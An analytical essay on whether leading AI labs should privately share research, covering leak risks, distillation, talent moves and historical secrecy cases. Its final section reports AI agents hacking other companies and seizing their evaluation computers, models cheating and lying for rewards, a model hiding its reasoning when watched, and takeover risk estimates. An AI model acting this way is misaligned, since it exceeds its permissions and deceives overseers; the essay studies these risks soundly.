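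Scholars disagree about how much of this restraint the exchange explains. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one also found that treaty signatories were less likely to start a weapons programme. A sharing group would run a similar risk, since methods it gave a lab for permitted work might also help with forbidden work.

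### Whether labs could check such a promise

Companies in the same country can make binding agreements more easily than states can, because a court can enforce a contract between them. A leading lab could in principle pay a rival to drop a dangerous line of work without sharing any methods, though competition law might forbid the deal.

Cheating would be harder to deal with. Stafford and Trager examined a version of their model in which the laggard can do research in secret. The pact can still survive, for example when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are very likely or very damaging. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery on each of several fixed dates. This can also work, but bad luck can end it, because a leader who has made no progress may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell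 that from cheating.

Secret research would tempt an AI lab more than it tempts the states in the model. In the model, a lagging state that cheats earns nothing from a hidden discovery until it uses the discovery openly, and an accident can expose the secret before then. But a lab could use a hidden AI system every day to speed up its own research without selling it to anyone.

A lab that stopped all research would soon have nothing to sell, so its promise would have to cover only a particular kind of work. Such a promise would be harder to verify than a reactor's fuel, which nuclear inspectors can account for, because in AI the same chips, staff and training run may produce both a better product and a more dangerous system. Labs could promise not to have AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement, a practice Amodei wants the law to limit. Evaluators inside a lab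 could check how much computing power its AI agents used for experiments and who had approved them. They would be much more likely to miss a few researchers with a clever idea than a large breach, which would need chips and people that are hard to hide.

Two equally advanced careful labs could not use this bargain, since neither has an older discovery that the other lacks. It better suits a leading lab and a rival some way behind. Even then, the model has only two players, whereas in a race between five labs, one dropping out leaves the other four competing.

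### OpenAI's pledge to help a rival

OpenAI made a one-sided version of this promise in its 2018 charter. It pledged to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

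OpenAI has not publicly invoked the pledge, and in late 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic and Google. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to finishing, and the pledge doesn't apply if OpenAI expects to finish first. The terms are worse for the trailing lab than in Stafford and Trager's pact, where it keeps receiving discoveries in return for standing aside. Under the charter, OpenAI would stop competing and hand over its expertise, and the rival would owe it nothing. A company with investors would struggle to do this unless the two labs had already agreed on compensation, such as shares in the winner.

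### The bird flu papers

American officials failed in the best-known attempt to share a dangerous finding only with people who needed it. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the methods and mutations. Scientists and health officials who needed the details would get them privately.

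About three months later the board changed its mind. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. New information in the revisions had persuaded most members that the work was less immediately useful to an attacker than they had feared, and more useful to health officials, who could watch for the same mutations in wild viruses.

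Nobody had managed to set up the private channel either. Officials would have had to decide who qualified, who would hold the data and how recipients in many countries would keep it secret. Export controls and freedom-of-information laws made this harder. A World Health Organization meeting in February had concluded that no such system could be ready soon and favoured publishing in full after a delay. Both papers appeared in mid-2012.

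Two AI companies would have an easier task because they have no duty to publish, can sign confidentiality agreements, and need to agree on only a few recipients. But they too would need to settle the rules before there was a finding to share, while neither knew which of them would benefit.

Secrecy can do harm even when nothing leaks. In 2013, scientists who had found what seemed to be a new form of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they thought no treatment worked against it. Other laboratories eventually received the strain and found that an existing antitoxin worked. The mistake had lasted longer than necessary because so few people could check the original claim. A sharing group might likewise guard a training method for months before anyone noticed that it didn't work at full scale.

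### Levels of secrecy, staged release and expulsion

A sharing group could adapt the rules that Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, wrote for itself. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up AGI development and sorts projects into three levels. A secret project has a written list of the people who know about it, which can include outsiders. Staff can discuss a private project with particular groups, such as another lab, and a public project with anybody. New work that might conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret.

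A named coordinator has access to every secret and private project, and each organisation's coordinator has access to joint projects. Current members can object to adding someone to a secret project, and the coordinator can refuse. Making a private project public requires the agreement of everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. For joint work, both organisations choose someone they trust to settle disagreements.

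Conjecture treated even some facts about published research as sensitive. It barred staff from revealing that the company was using, or interested in, a known technique for training networks faster, because that would draw attention to the technique. Members of a sharing group would have the same problem, since a competitor who learns which of ten published ideas they adopted can skip testing the other nine.

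Keeping the lists short matters because the risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people on them. If each of 30 people has a 99 percent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is $0.99^{30}$, or 74 percent. If each has a 95 percent chance, it is 21 percent. With 200 people across several labs, each with a 99 percent chance, it is 13 percent. These figures assume that each person's discretion is independent of everyone else's, which is only roughly true.

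Such rules slow down research. A busy coordinator can hold up a project for weeks, and getting everyone's agreement becomes harder as the list grows. Enforcement is also weaker between organisations than within one. Conjecture could dismiss an employee who leaked deliberately, including a senior leader, but with other organisations it relied mostly on the fear of a ruined reputation. Conjecture thought this was enough in a small field, but it may not be between companies with billions of dollars at stake.

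Evaluators inside each lab could tell the group whether members were following the rules. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could apply one standard to both, though secrets might also leak through it. Its current access at Anthropic excludes model architecture, so METR could check the company's precautions but not whether it had given the other members its best designs.

The group can limit the damage from admitting the wrong lab by releasing findings in stages. Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A new member might at first receive only year-old methods, then more recent ones once evaluators confirmed that it was keeping its safety commitments. If it broke them, the others would stop sharing with it and expel it.

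Expulsion cannot make a lab forget what it has learned, so the threat is only as strong as the value of the research still to come. Suppose each new batch of findings is worth $b$ to a member, and there is a probability $r$ that the exchange survives until the next batch. The batches still to come are then worth

$$b(r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots) = \frac{br}{1-r}$$

A member that cares only about its own gain will break the rules if doing so is worth more than the future batches it would lose. Those batches are worth $9b$ when $r$ is 0.9, but only $b$ when $r$ falls to 0.5.

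As the members approach the critical level, they will expect the exchange to end soon, and the threat of expulsion will weaken just as a breach becomes most dangerous. Stafford and Trager's pact has the same weakness, because it works only while each new discovery is unlikely to be the last. Members could add a penalty that doesn't depend on future research. For example, each could deposit a large sum with a third party, who would pay it to the other members if evaluators found that the depositor had committed a serious breach.

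## How shared research gets out

Deposits and expulsion may deter a member from breaking the rules on purpose, but research can also get out when every member tries to protect it. A lab can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers and let staff use the model without copying the file. It can't confine a training method this way, because the people who work with the method have to understand it. They keep code on their computers, discuss results in messages and meetings, and take what they know with them when they leave.

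Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easily a lab can protect it. Their example, the attention mechanism, is the central idea of the transformer but is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

### What sharing does to a secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that determine how hard an insight is to protect, and two that determine how valuable it is to whoever takes it. Joining a sharing group changes all six, mostly for the worse.

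Size is how much information the insight contains. One person can memorise a tuning trick, but a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes it somewhat harder to leak. A lab that wants another lab to use the pipeline has to explain it, though, and a good explanation is much shorter than the code, so it leaks more easily.

Access is the number of people who need the insight for their work. Even in one lab, these people usually include the engineers who run the computers as well as the researchers, and each lab that joins the group adds its own.

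An insight's medium is where it exists, such as in code, in documents or only in somebody's head. After a lab shares the insight, it also exists in a write-up, in the notes of joint meetings, and on another company's computers, which the lab doesn't control.

Observability is how much outsiders can infer from a product's behaviour, speed or price. Competitors may attribute one lab's sudden improvement at long calculations to better data or more chips, but the same improvement in two members' models within a few months is a much better clue that they share a technique.

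Transferability is how well an insight works on other models, chips and tasks. A trick that depends on one lab's unusual hardware is of little use to a thief or to the other members, so the group would mostly exchange methods that work elsewhere too. Once a second lab has confirmed that a method works on its own systems, a thief who gets the notes can skip much of the testing.

Shelf life is how long an insight stays valuable before something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it. If an outside lab would have discovered a method in six months, the group loses almost all of its advantage if the method leaks in the first week, but very little if it leaks in the fifth month. Sharing only older methods is therefore safer, but those are the methods other members are most likely to have already.

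### Why security experts worry most about people

The list comes from a RAND study based on the judgement of 20 experts, most of them in security. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten took part remotely. Eight also gave interviews. The experts considered which routes of loss were feasible for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with 1,000 dollars and a few days to a state that spends up to a billion dollars over several years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes and defined five security levels, one for each class of attacker.

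An earlier RAND report on protecting model weights covered 38 of the routes. The other six matter mainly because people can see, hear and repeat an idea. Two involve people talking, either former employees or current staff whom someone draws out in friendly conversation. Three involve watching or listening, and the last involves tampering with a model's training data so that the model later reveals secrets.

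The experts consistently ranked attempts to get information through people, known as human intelligence, as the most serious threat. They worried about spies and bribes, and about employees who say too much at a conference or over dinner. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which technical details their employer considers secret. Former employees may not realise that something they know is secret.

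A sharing group would make it harder for its staff to keep research confidential. A researcher at a lab that shares nothing can follow the simple rule of never discussing unpublished methods with outsiders. In a sharing group, the researcher might be allowed to discuss one project, but not another, with a visitor from another member lab, and might not be allowed to discuss either project with the visitor's colleagues.

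Several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, were feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. They succeed mainly because the defender has been careless. An internal AI assistant can also reveal secrets by accident if it can read a lab's whole codebase and answers questions from staff who aren't supposed to see all of it. Members who pooled their code would have to limit what their AI tools could read, as well as what their employees could.

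These findings are expert opinions about how feasible each route is, not a count of how often labs have lost secrets that way. A proper count may be impossible because labs rarely announce their leaks. Only one of the 20 participants listed AI research as an area of expertise, while three specialised in human intelligence.

### Fewer people or more people

The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that each person has only the part they need for their work. Private sharing does the opposite by giving the same knowledge to people at other companies.

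They illustrate the defence with an imaginary lab that has discovered a much cheaper way to train models. A researcher who chooses training data on another team needs to know how the savings depend on the data. Without compartments, a colleague posts the entire method in a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the second security level, the team that developed the method sends her a summary that answers only her question. At the third, the summary passes through a monitored channel, and each project has a code name and its own confidentiality agreement. The fourth adds separate encryption for each compartment. At the fifth, the two teams work in separate secure buildings, and she doesn't know who is on the other team.

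A sharing group could also exchange summaries. One lab could tell another that an approach had failed, or how much computing power a technique had saved, without describing the technique. That would prevent some duplicated work, but a lab would still need the details of a technique to train a better model with it.

Every extra person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. If each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that $n$ people keep it for the year is $0.99^n$.

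| People who know the secret | Chance that it survives a year | Time until a leak is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 17 months |
| 100 | 37% | 8 months |
| 200 | 13% | 4 months |

If 50 people at one lab know a secret and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the lab has a 61 percent chance of keeping it for a year. Sharing it with three similar labs lowers that chance to 13 percent. To get back to 61 percent, each person's yearly chance of leaking would have to fall to about 0.25 percent.

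If the group divides the method into four parts, and 50 of the 200 people know each part, the chance that at least one part leaks during the year is still 87 percent. But the chance that all four leak is only about 2 percent, so an outside lab is much less likely to get the whole method. However, somebody at each lab has to put the parts together to train a model. If ten people at each of the four labs know everything, the chance that none of these 40 leaks the method is 67 percent, slightly better than for one lab that told 50 people.

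The 1 percent figure is invented, and leaks aren't independent. A whole team may leave for a competitor together, and one break-in can expose the files of hundreds of employees. If the average risk per person is the same, this clustering makes a year without any leak more likely than the formula implies. But the formula leaves out routes that don't require anyone to talk, such as hacking and inference from a product. Also, not every leak matters, since a competitor may hear about a method and not believe that it works.

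*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024, gives a reason to think that a group of labs could keep secrets better than its members do now. He estimated that thousands of people across the leading labs had access to the most important secrets, although probably only dozens at any one lab needed the key details of a given breakthrough. If 1,000 people at a lab can read about a method, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it within a year, it has almost no chance of staying secret that long. If two labs each cut the number to 50 before sharing, the chance would be 37 percent. So a group that required labs to restrict access before joining could have fewer leaks than before, though each lab would be safer still if it made the same cuts and shared nothing.

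Aschenbrenner also pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though employees told him they could ruin their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour. The comparison is encouraging but has limits. Trading firms don't sell the public products that embody their methods, and many pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months. California, where several leading AI labs have their headquarters, doesn't enforce agreements that bar people from working for a competitor.

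Stricter secrecy also reduces the speed that sharing is supposed to provide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels to be little burden and the third to be about as demanding as the rules at security-conscious defence contractors. The fourth would restrict foreign travel and remote work. The fifth might require some staff to live on site, and would limit access to people with clearance from a single country. That limit would rule out most exchanges between American and British labs and exclude many of the researchers they employ. The experts mostly agreed that these measures would be effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets justified them.

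### Staff who change labs

The simplest way for a researcher to carry methods to another lab is to take a job there, and labs pay a great deal to recruit researchers. Some offers reached nine figures, spread over several years, according to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025).

The engineer in that case, Xuechen Li, was one of about 20 who worked on xAI's Grok model early on, which gave him broad access to the company's methods. In August 2025 xAI accused him of copying confidential files to a personal system before leaving for a job at OpenAI. It alleged that the files could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work. xAI had reason to exaggerate their value, but even a small team can evidently know most of what matters about a leading model.

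Li was one of eight engineers and executives who, according to xAI, left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer. xAI also sued OpenAI. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, dismissed that case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains that some American courts accept a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, which lets a company act against a former employee whose new job is so similar that he can't avoid using the company's secrets. California rejects the doctrine. A company there has to show that the new employer itself acquired, disclosed or used a secret, not just that it hired people who knew one.

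xAI's second attempt rested on one event. Li had allegedly described methods for reinforcement learning and post-training on Grok 4 in a recruiting presentation at OpenAI. Lin dismissed the case for good in June, as Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026) reports. xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers had reason to know they were hearing trade secrets. Even if they did hear some, merely receiving information that a candidate volunteers doesn't count as acquiring it unlawfully. The ruling didn't establish whether Li had disclosed anything.

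A sharing group can't count on the courts to stop an outside lab from hiring its members' staff and learning from them. Using a stolen method would still be unlawful, but a member would have to discover that the outside lab had used it in its training runs. The departing employee is easier to sue, though damages from one engineer won't make the method secret again. Sharing makes each departure more damaging because a researcher who leaves one member may know the best methods of all of them. An outside lab could recruit from whichever member paid worst or had the unhappiest staff.

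Members also need to exchange their research carefully if they want any legal protection for it. A company loses its rights to a trade secret if it doesn't take reasonable steps to protect it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026). A confidentiality agreement and a list of recipients would help show that the group had taken such steps, while an informal chat between friends at two labs might not.

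Similar disputes have arisen outside model training. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over hardware secrets, and OpenAI countersued in November. OpenAI accused Apple of learning its plans from an employee who had spent six months at OpenAI and then returned to Apple. OpenAI says 400 people have moved to it from Apple, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. No group could vet or monitor that many people individually.

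### Copying the models that members sell

An outside lab can train its own model on the answers of a member's model, which is called distillation. This can give the lab much of the benefit of the member's methods without revealing them, particularly if the answers include the model's reasoning.

The scale of distillation has grown quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September, it had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to people linked to Alibaba, peaking at almost 3 million a day, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

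Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They also wrote that distillation had significantly shortened development and cut costs, but gave no figure for the time saved. Their list of American models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train V3 and R1 is hard to accept as written, because it includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released about seven months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions, but not for the R1 that surprised the industry in January 2025.

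Anthropic doesn't know exactly how much its competitors gained either. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the improvement "meaningful" and "substantial" but could not quantify it, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. The Chinese government rejects the allegations. Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that distillation was common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold China back, as reported by Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. He is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic says so too. The dispute is over doing it to another company's model without permission. (American labs face similar complaints about the data they took from other people, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers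 accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out.)

Defences can make copying harder. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that, by its own measurements, new safeguards had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers obtained by 90 to 99 percent, while wrongly blocking fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also said it had given up several trillion tokens of paid traffic to achieve this and didn't know how long the defences would last, as Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Outside labs can also buy records of conversations that legitimate customers have had with a model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation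 attacks* (2026) describes this as a reason labs may never stop distillation entirely.

When labs share research, one member's weak defences become a problem for all the others. Once every member has trained its models with the group's best methods, an outside lab can pick whichever model is easiest to copy and train its own model on the answers. Good defences turn away paying customers, so a member short of money will be tempted to relax them. The group would need common rules about how members sell their models and how much of a model's reasoning customers may see.

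Outside labs can use a strong model as a research assistant too. According to Exame, Anthropic said Alibaba had used Claude for AI research, including on reinforcement learning and model architecture. A lab that does this may rediscover a secret method without copying anything. This use would be hard to block, because a competitor's questions about machine learning look much like a university's.

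### What a product gives away

Competitors can sometimes learn what to work on just from seeing a new product. Reverse-engineering a product on sale is generally lawful, so the group would have no legal remedy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

OpenAI released the first version of its o1 reasoning model in September 2024. The company hid the model's full reasoning from users, but announced that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning and that the answers improved when the model spent longer thinking. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on several tests.

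The four months don't reliably measure how fast a secret spreads. DeepSeek had published a reinforcement-learning method for mathematics in February 2024, so it was already working in the right direction and might have built a reasoning model without o1. Distillation may also have helped. Still, once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, a competitor could put many more people and chips into it with much less fear of wasting them. A sharing group that wanted to keep such a discovery secret for a year would have to stop all its members from selling products based on it.

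GPT-3 is an older example that lets us compare knowing that something works with knowing how to do it. OpenAI described the model, then by far its most capable language model, in May 2020. In a set of case studies from 2022, a researcher examined nine other large language models, most of them comparable with GPT-3, to work out how their developers had caught up. The researcher combined published papers with interviews and gave rough estimates, many with wide ranges.

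Details of the method helped less than one might expect. If the developer of a model like GPT-3 published all its training settings, another developer would need about 8 percent less computing power to reproduce it (plausible range 1 to 20 percent). EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, copied some of GPT-3's settings and probably saved about two weeks. OpenAI's training code would have saved EleutherAI perhaps two months but Meta only about two weeks, because Meta had far more engineers. The biggest obstacles were getting enough computing power and finding people who could train such a large model.

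Knowing that GPT-3 existed may have brought forward similar work at Google and DeepMind by about six months, with an estimated range of 1 to 18 months. GPT-3 showed that a much larger model could do many tasks without special training. Other labs already had the skill to build one and mainly lacked a good reason to spend the money. Where outside labs are as strong as Google was, leaking the fact that an approach works might therefore hurt a sharing group more than leaking the code.

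OpenAI also kept secret the software it had used to train GPT-3, but this had little lasting effect. Researchers led by NVIDIA later published their own tools for training very large models, and several developers built on them. When one lab withholds knowledge, others may develop a substitute and publish it. A sharing group can't prevent that, because it doesn't control what everyone else releases.

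In 2022, even the leading companies nearly always published their models' designs and training settings. They now withhold most of this, so a leaked method is probably worth more, and competitors have more reason to hire the people who know it or distil the finished model. But secrecy has not kept followers further behind. Freely downloadable models took more than two years to match GPT-3, while the best ones now trail the leading closed models by months. Many more companies now have the money, chips and experienced staff to follow, so this doesn't show that secrecy is useless, but it suggests that a group can't rely on secrecy alone to keep well-funded competitors years behind.

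### Physicists and the secret of fission

Before the Second World War, physicists voluntarily tried to keep a dangerous discovery among themselves. In early 1939, experiments at Columbia University suggested that a uranium nucleus releases about two neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons could split other nuclei, so a chain reaction, and possibly a bomb, might be feasible. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists involved, wanted his colleagues to continue the research but stop publishing it, so that it wouldn't help Nazi Germany build a bomb first. Niels Bohr objected that secrecy must never enter physics, according to the account quoted in *Situational Awareness*.

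The first attempt to keep fission research secret failed because one important group wouldn't join. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris turned down Szilard's appeal and published its neutron measurements that spring. The Columbia physicists then published theirs, since there was little left to protect. Within days of one of the French papers, physicists in Germany wrote to their government about the military uses of fission. A sharing group today would have the same problem if any capable lab close to the same discovery preferred to publish.

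Secrecy worked better once the war had begun and more physicists accepted the need for it. In the autumn of 1940, Enrico Fermi finished measurements suggesting that graphite could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but eventually agreed. A few months later, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. He had no published American figure to check his own against, and the German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce.

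*Situational Awareness* treats this as the decisive mistake of the German project, which may be too strong. German officials also thought that sufficiently pure graphite would be too expensive, and their project never received anything like the resources of the American one. But the case shows that withholding a single measurement can matter. Keeping Fermi's result secret was valuable partly because the result would have corrected a rival's mistake, and a sharing group's records of failed and successful experiments could be worth keeping secret for the same reason.

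In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. An outside lab could make a similar inference if several careful labs suddenly stopped discussing the same topic.

The leaders of the American bomb project also had to choose between restricting what scientists knew and working faster. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each scientist to know only what his own job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded him to allow much freer discussion among the scientists there, because they solved problems faster when they understood the whole project.

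One of those scientists was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos in 1944 as part of a British team, under an agreement between the United States and Britain to pool their atomic research. The Americans had relied on British security checks. Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist whom the laboratory had recruited directly, not through the sharing agreement, also passed on information about the design.

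The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Espionage had saved its scientists much trial and error, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. A well-funded AI lab that obtained a new training method might already have the chips, data and staff to use it.

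## How private sharing can still speed up the whole field

A sharing group could speed up its competitors even if no member leaked anything. Its members sell products, raise money and buy chips in the same markets as outside labs, and outside labs react to what they see there. If those labs speed up enough, the group's lead shrinks.

### Products, money and exclusion

A new product shows competitors that an approach works, as GPT-3 and o1 did, and gives outsiders something to experiment with. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently thought of having the model write out its reasoning step by step, according to *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 essay by the safety researcher Paul Christiano. OpenAI's staff had discussed this before training the model. The idea didn't spread far at first, because few people had access to GPT-3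 and the technique didn't yet work very well. But OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long once outsiders had the model.

Better products also bring money into the industry. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at more than 65 billion dollars in August 2026 and credited coding and agent work for its rapid growth. They judged that by then two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, could do many of the same tasks. Investors and governments that see that much revenue have a reason to fund followers as well as leaders. A Chinese state fund of about 8 billion dollars, for example, helps support Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some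 of the money goes into designing and making more AI chips. Chip makers will sell to any lab that can pay, unless export controls forbid it.

In the short run, private sharing may leave outside labs with fewer chips. Chip factories take years to build, so members that earn more from better methods can outbid outside labs for the existing supply. Revenue may also stay with the leaders. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to hundreds of models, closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue between May and September 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. But that figure is old, and Chinese models' share of business use there, measured by text processed, rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in July 2026, according to @IT.

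A lab that learns its rivals have joined forces may spend more or look for partners of its own. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark makes this argument about countries in his essay *The Hopium Wars*. Dario Amodei had proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. Tegmark replied that this would virtually guarantee that China did the same, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is obviously racing to build superintelligence now, but they think it may feel compelled to if it believes the United States is.

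They also criticised Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead would let the United States use part of it for safety. The plan depends on China accepting American leadership without starting a war to prevent it, and on the American government wanting to use the lead for safety. A private exchange between two or three companies is a much weaker provocation than a national programme, but if all the members were American, officials in Beijing might not see much difference.

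Two cases offer some evidence of how people react to being cut off, or to the threat of it. In June 2026 a US export order barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026) describes how Anthropic had to shut off the service for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, now cites the episode as a reason for businesses to run open models themselves. In July, after the White House suggested banning American companies from using Chinese models, 235 companies signed a letter within days opposing restrictions on open models. Neither case involved a sharing group, and the letter was lobbying, not joint research. Still, customers who want a supplier that nobody can switch off will often end up paying an outside lab.

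Outside labs could also pool their research. Several of the strongest already publish their models' weights, so they have less to lose by cooperating. The Chinese state could press the four companies it supports to work together.

### What spillover does to the lead

The *spillover*, written $s$ here, is the fraction of the group's speed-up that outside labs also obtain, by these routes or through leaks. In the earlier example, sharing makes the careful labs 1.2 times as fast, so they reach the critical level in month 20 instead of month 24. The outside lab is 30 months away at its normal speed. With spillover it runs at $1 + 0.2s$ times that speed, and the lead in months is

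$$\frac{30}{1+0.2s} - 20$$

Without sharing, the lead was 6 months. The last column of the table divides the 4 months that everyone loses by the number of months that sharing adds to the lead. Sharing is worthwhile only if a month of lead is worth more than that many lost months.

| Spillover | Outside lab arrives | Lead | Required value of a month of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | month 30 | 10 months | 1 |
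| 0.25 | month 28.6 | 8.6 months | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | month 27.3 | 7.3 months | 3.1 |
| 0.75 | month 26.1 | 6.1 months | 46 |
| 1 | month 25 | 5 months | no value is enough |

At a spillover of 0.5, sharing adds only 1.3 months to the lead, so a month of lead must be worth more than about 3.1 earlier months to make up for the 4 months lost. This threshold assumes that the careful labs spend all of the extra lead on safety. If they spend only half, it doubles to about 6.3.

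Once the spillover exceeds about 0.77, sharing shortens the lead, because the same percentage speed-up saves more months for a lab that has further to go. At a spillover of 1, the outside lab saves 5 months and the careful labs save 4. If the outside lab were 48 months away, a spillover of about 0.45 would shorten the lead, but it would still be about two years.

Delay also matters. Suppose the outside lab eventually gets the whole speed-up, but only after 6 months. It arrives in month 26, so the careful labs' lead is still 6 months, as it was before anyone shared anything, and everyone has lost 4 months.

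These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the spillover from a private exchange between leading labs. The best available evidence is how well followers have kept up as the leaders got faster. Raschka found that DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind that November. METR estimated that Anthropic nearly doubled its speed after October 2025. If a follower had started four months behind a leader that sped up that much, and had kept to its old speed, it would have been about eight months behind after a year. The best followers must therefore have sped up about as much as the leaders did.

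Mozilla similarly estimated that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models and calls its report partly advocacy.

This is consistent with a spillover close to 1 but doesn't prove it. Followers may have sped up for the same reasons as the leaders, such as using AI to write their code, without gaining anything from the leaders' progress. Benchmarks may also overstate followers' abilities. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on tests of hacking ability, which are closer to what makes a system dangerous. For a well-funded outside lab, a spillover above one half over two years seems more likely than not, and at that level the case for sharing depends on late months being very valuable.

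Members could reduce the spillover by holding back their best systems, but Rodriguez points out that each week a company waits gives rivals a chance to release something better and win over its customers, investors and researchers.

### When the careful lab causes the accident

The lead measures only how long the careful labs have before the outside lab builds a comparable system. But a careful lab's own system could also cause the catastrophe, and sharing means that system is built 4 months sooner, however large the spillover is.

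Christiano (November 2026) estimated in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would carry roughly a 50% chance of an AI takeover. He worried mainly that developers train models by rewarding high scores, and models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly.

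Christiano's main example comes from OpenAI, a leading lab. In July 2026, its agents hacked other companies, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and took over the computers that ran their own evaluation. He thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not try to seize control completely. OpenAI would be an obvious candidate for a sharing group, and better methods would have given it more capable agents sooner.

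Careful labs may also find it harder to notice a problem. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's Astra model wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it somebody was reading. Staff at these companies seem to share the concern. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* describes a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American frontier labs asked the government to help develop ways to pace the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the letter.

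Suppose, as an invented example, that the careful labs' system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the outside lab's has a 40 percent chance, and the two are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 46 percent. If sharing gives the careful labs a longer lead, and they use it to find a fix that lowers the outside lab's risk to 30 percent, the total falls to 37 percent. But sharing also gives the careful labs less time to prepare. If their own risk rises above about 23 percent as a result, the total is higher than it was without sharing.

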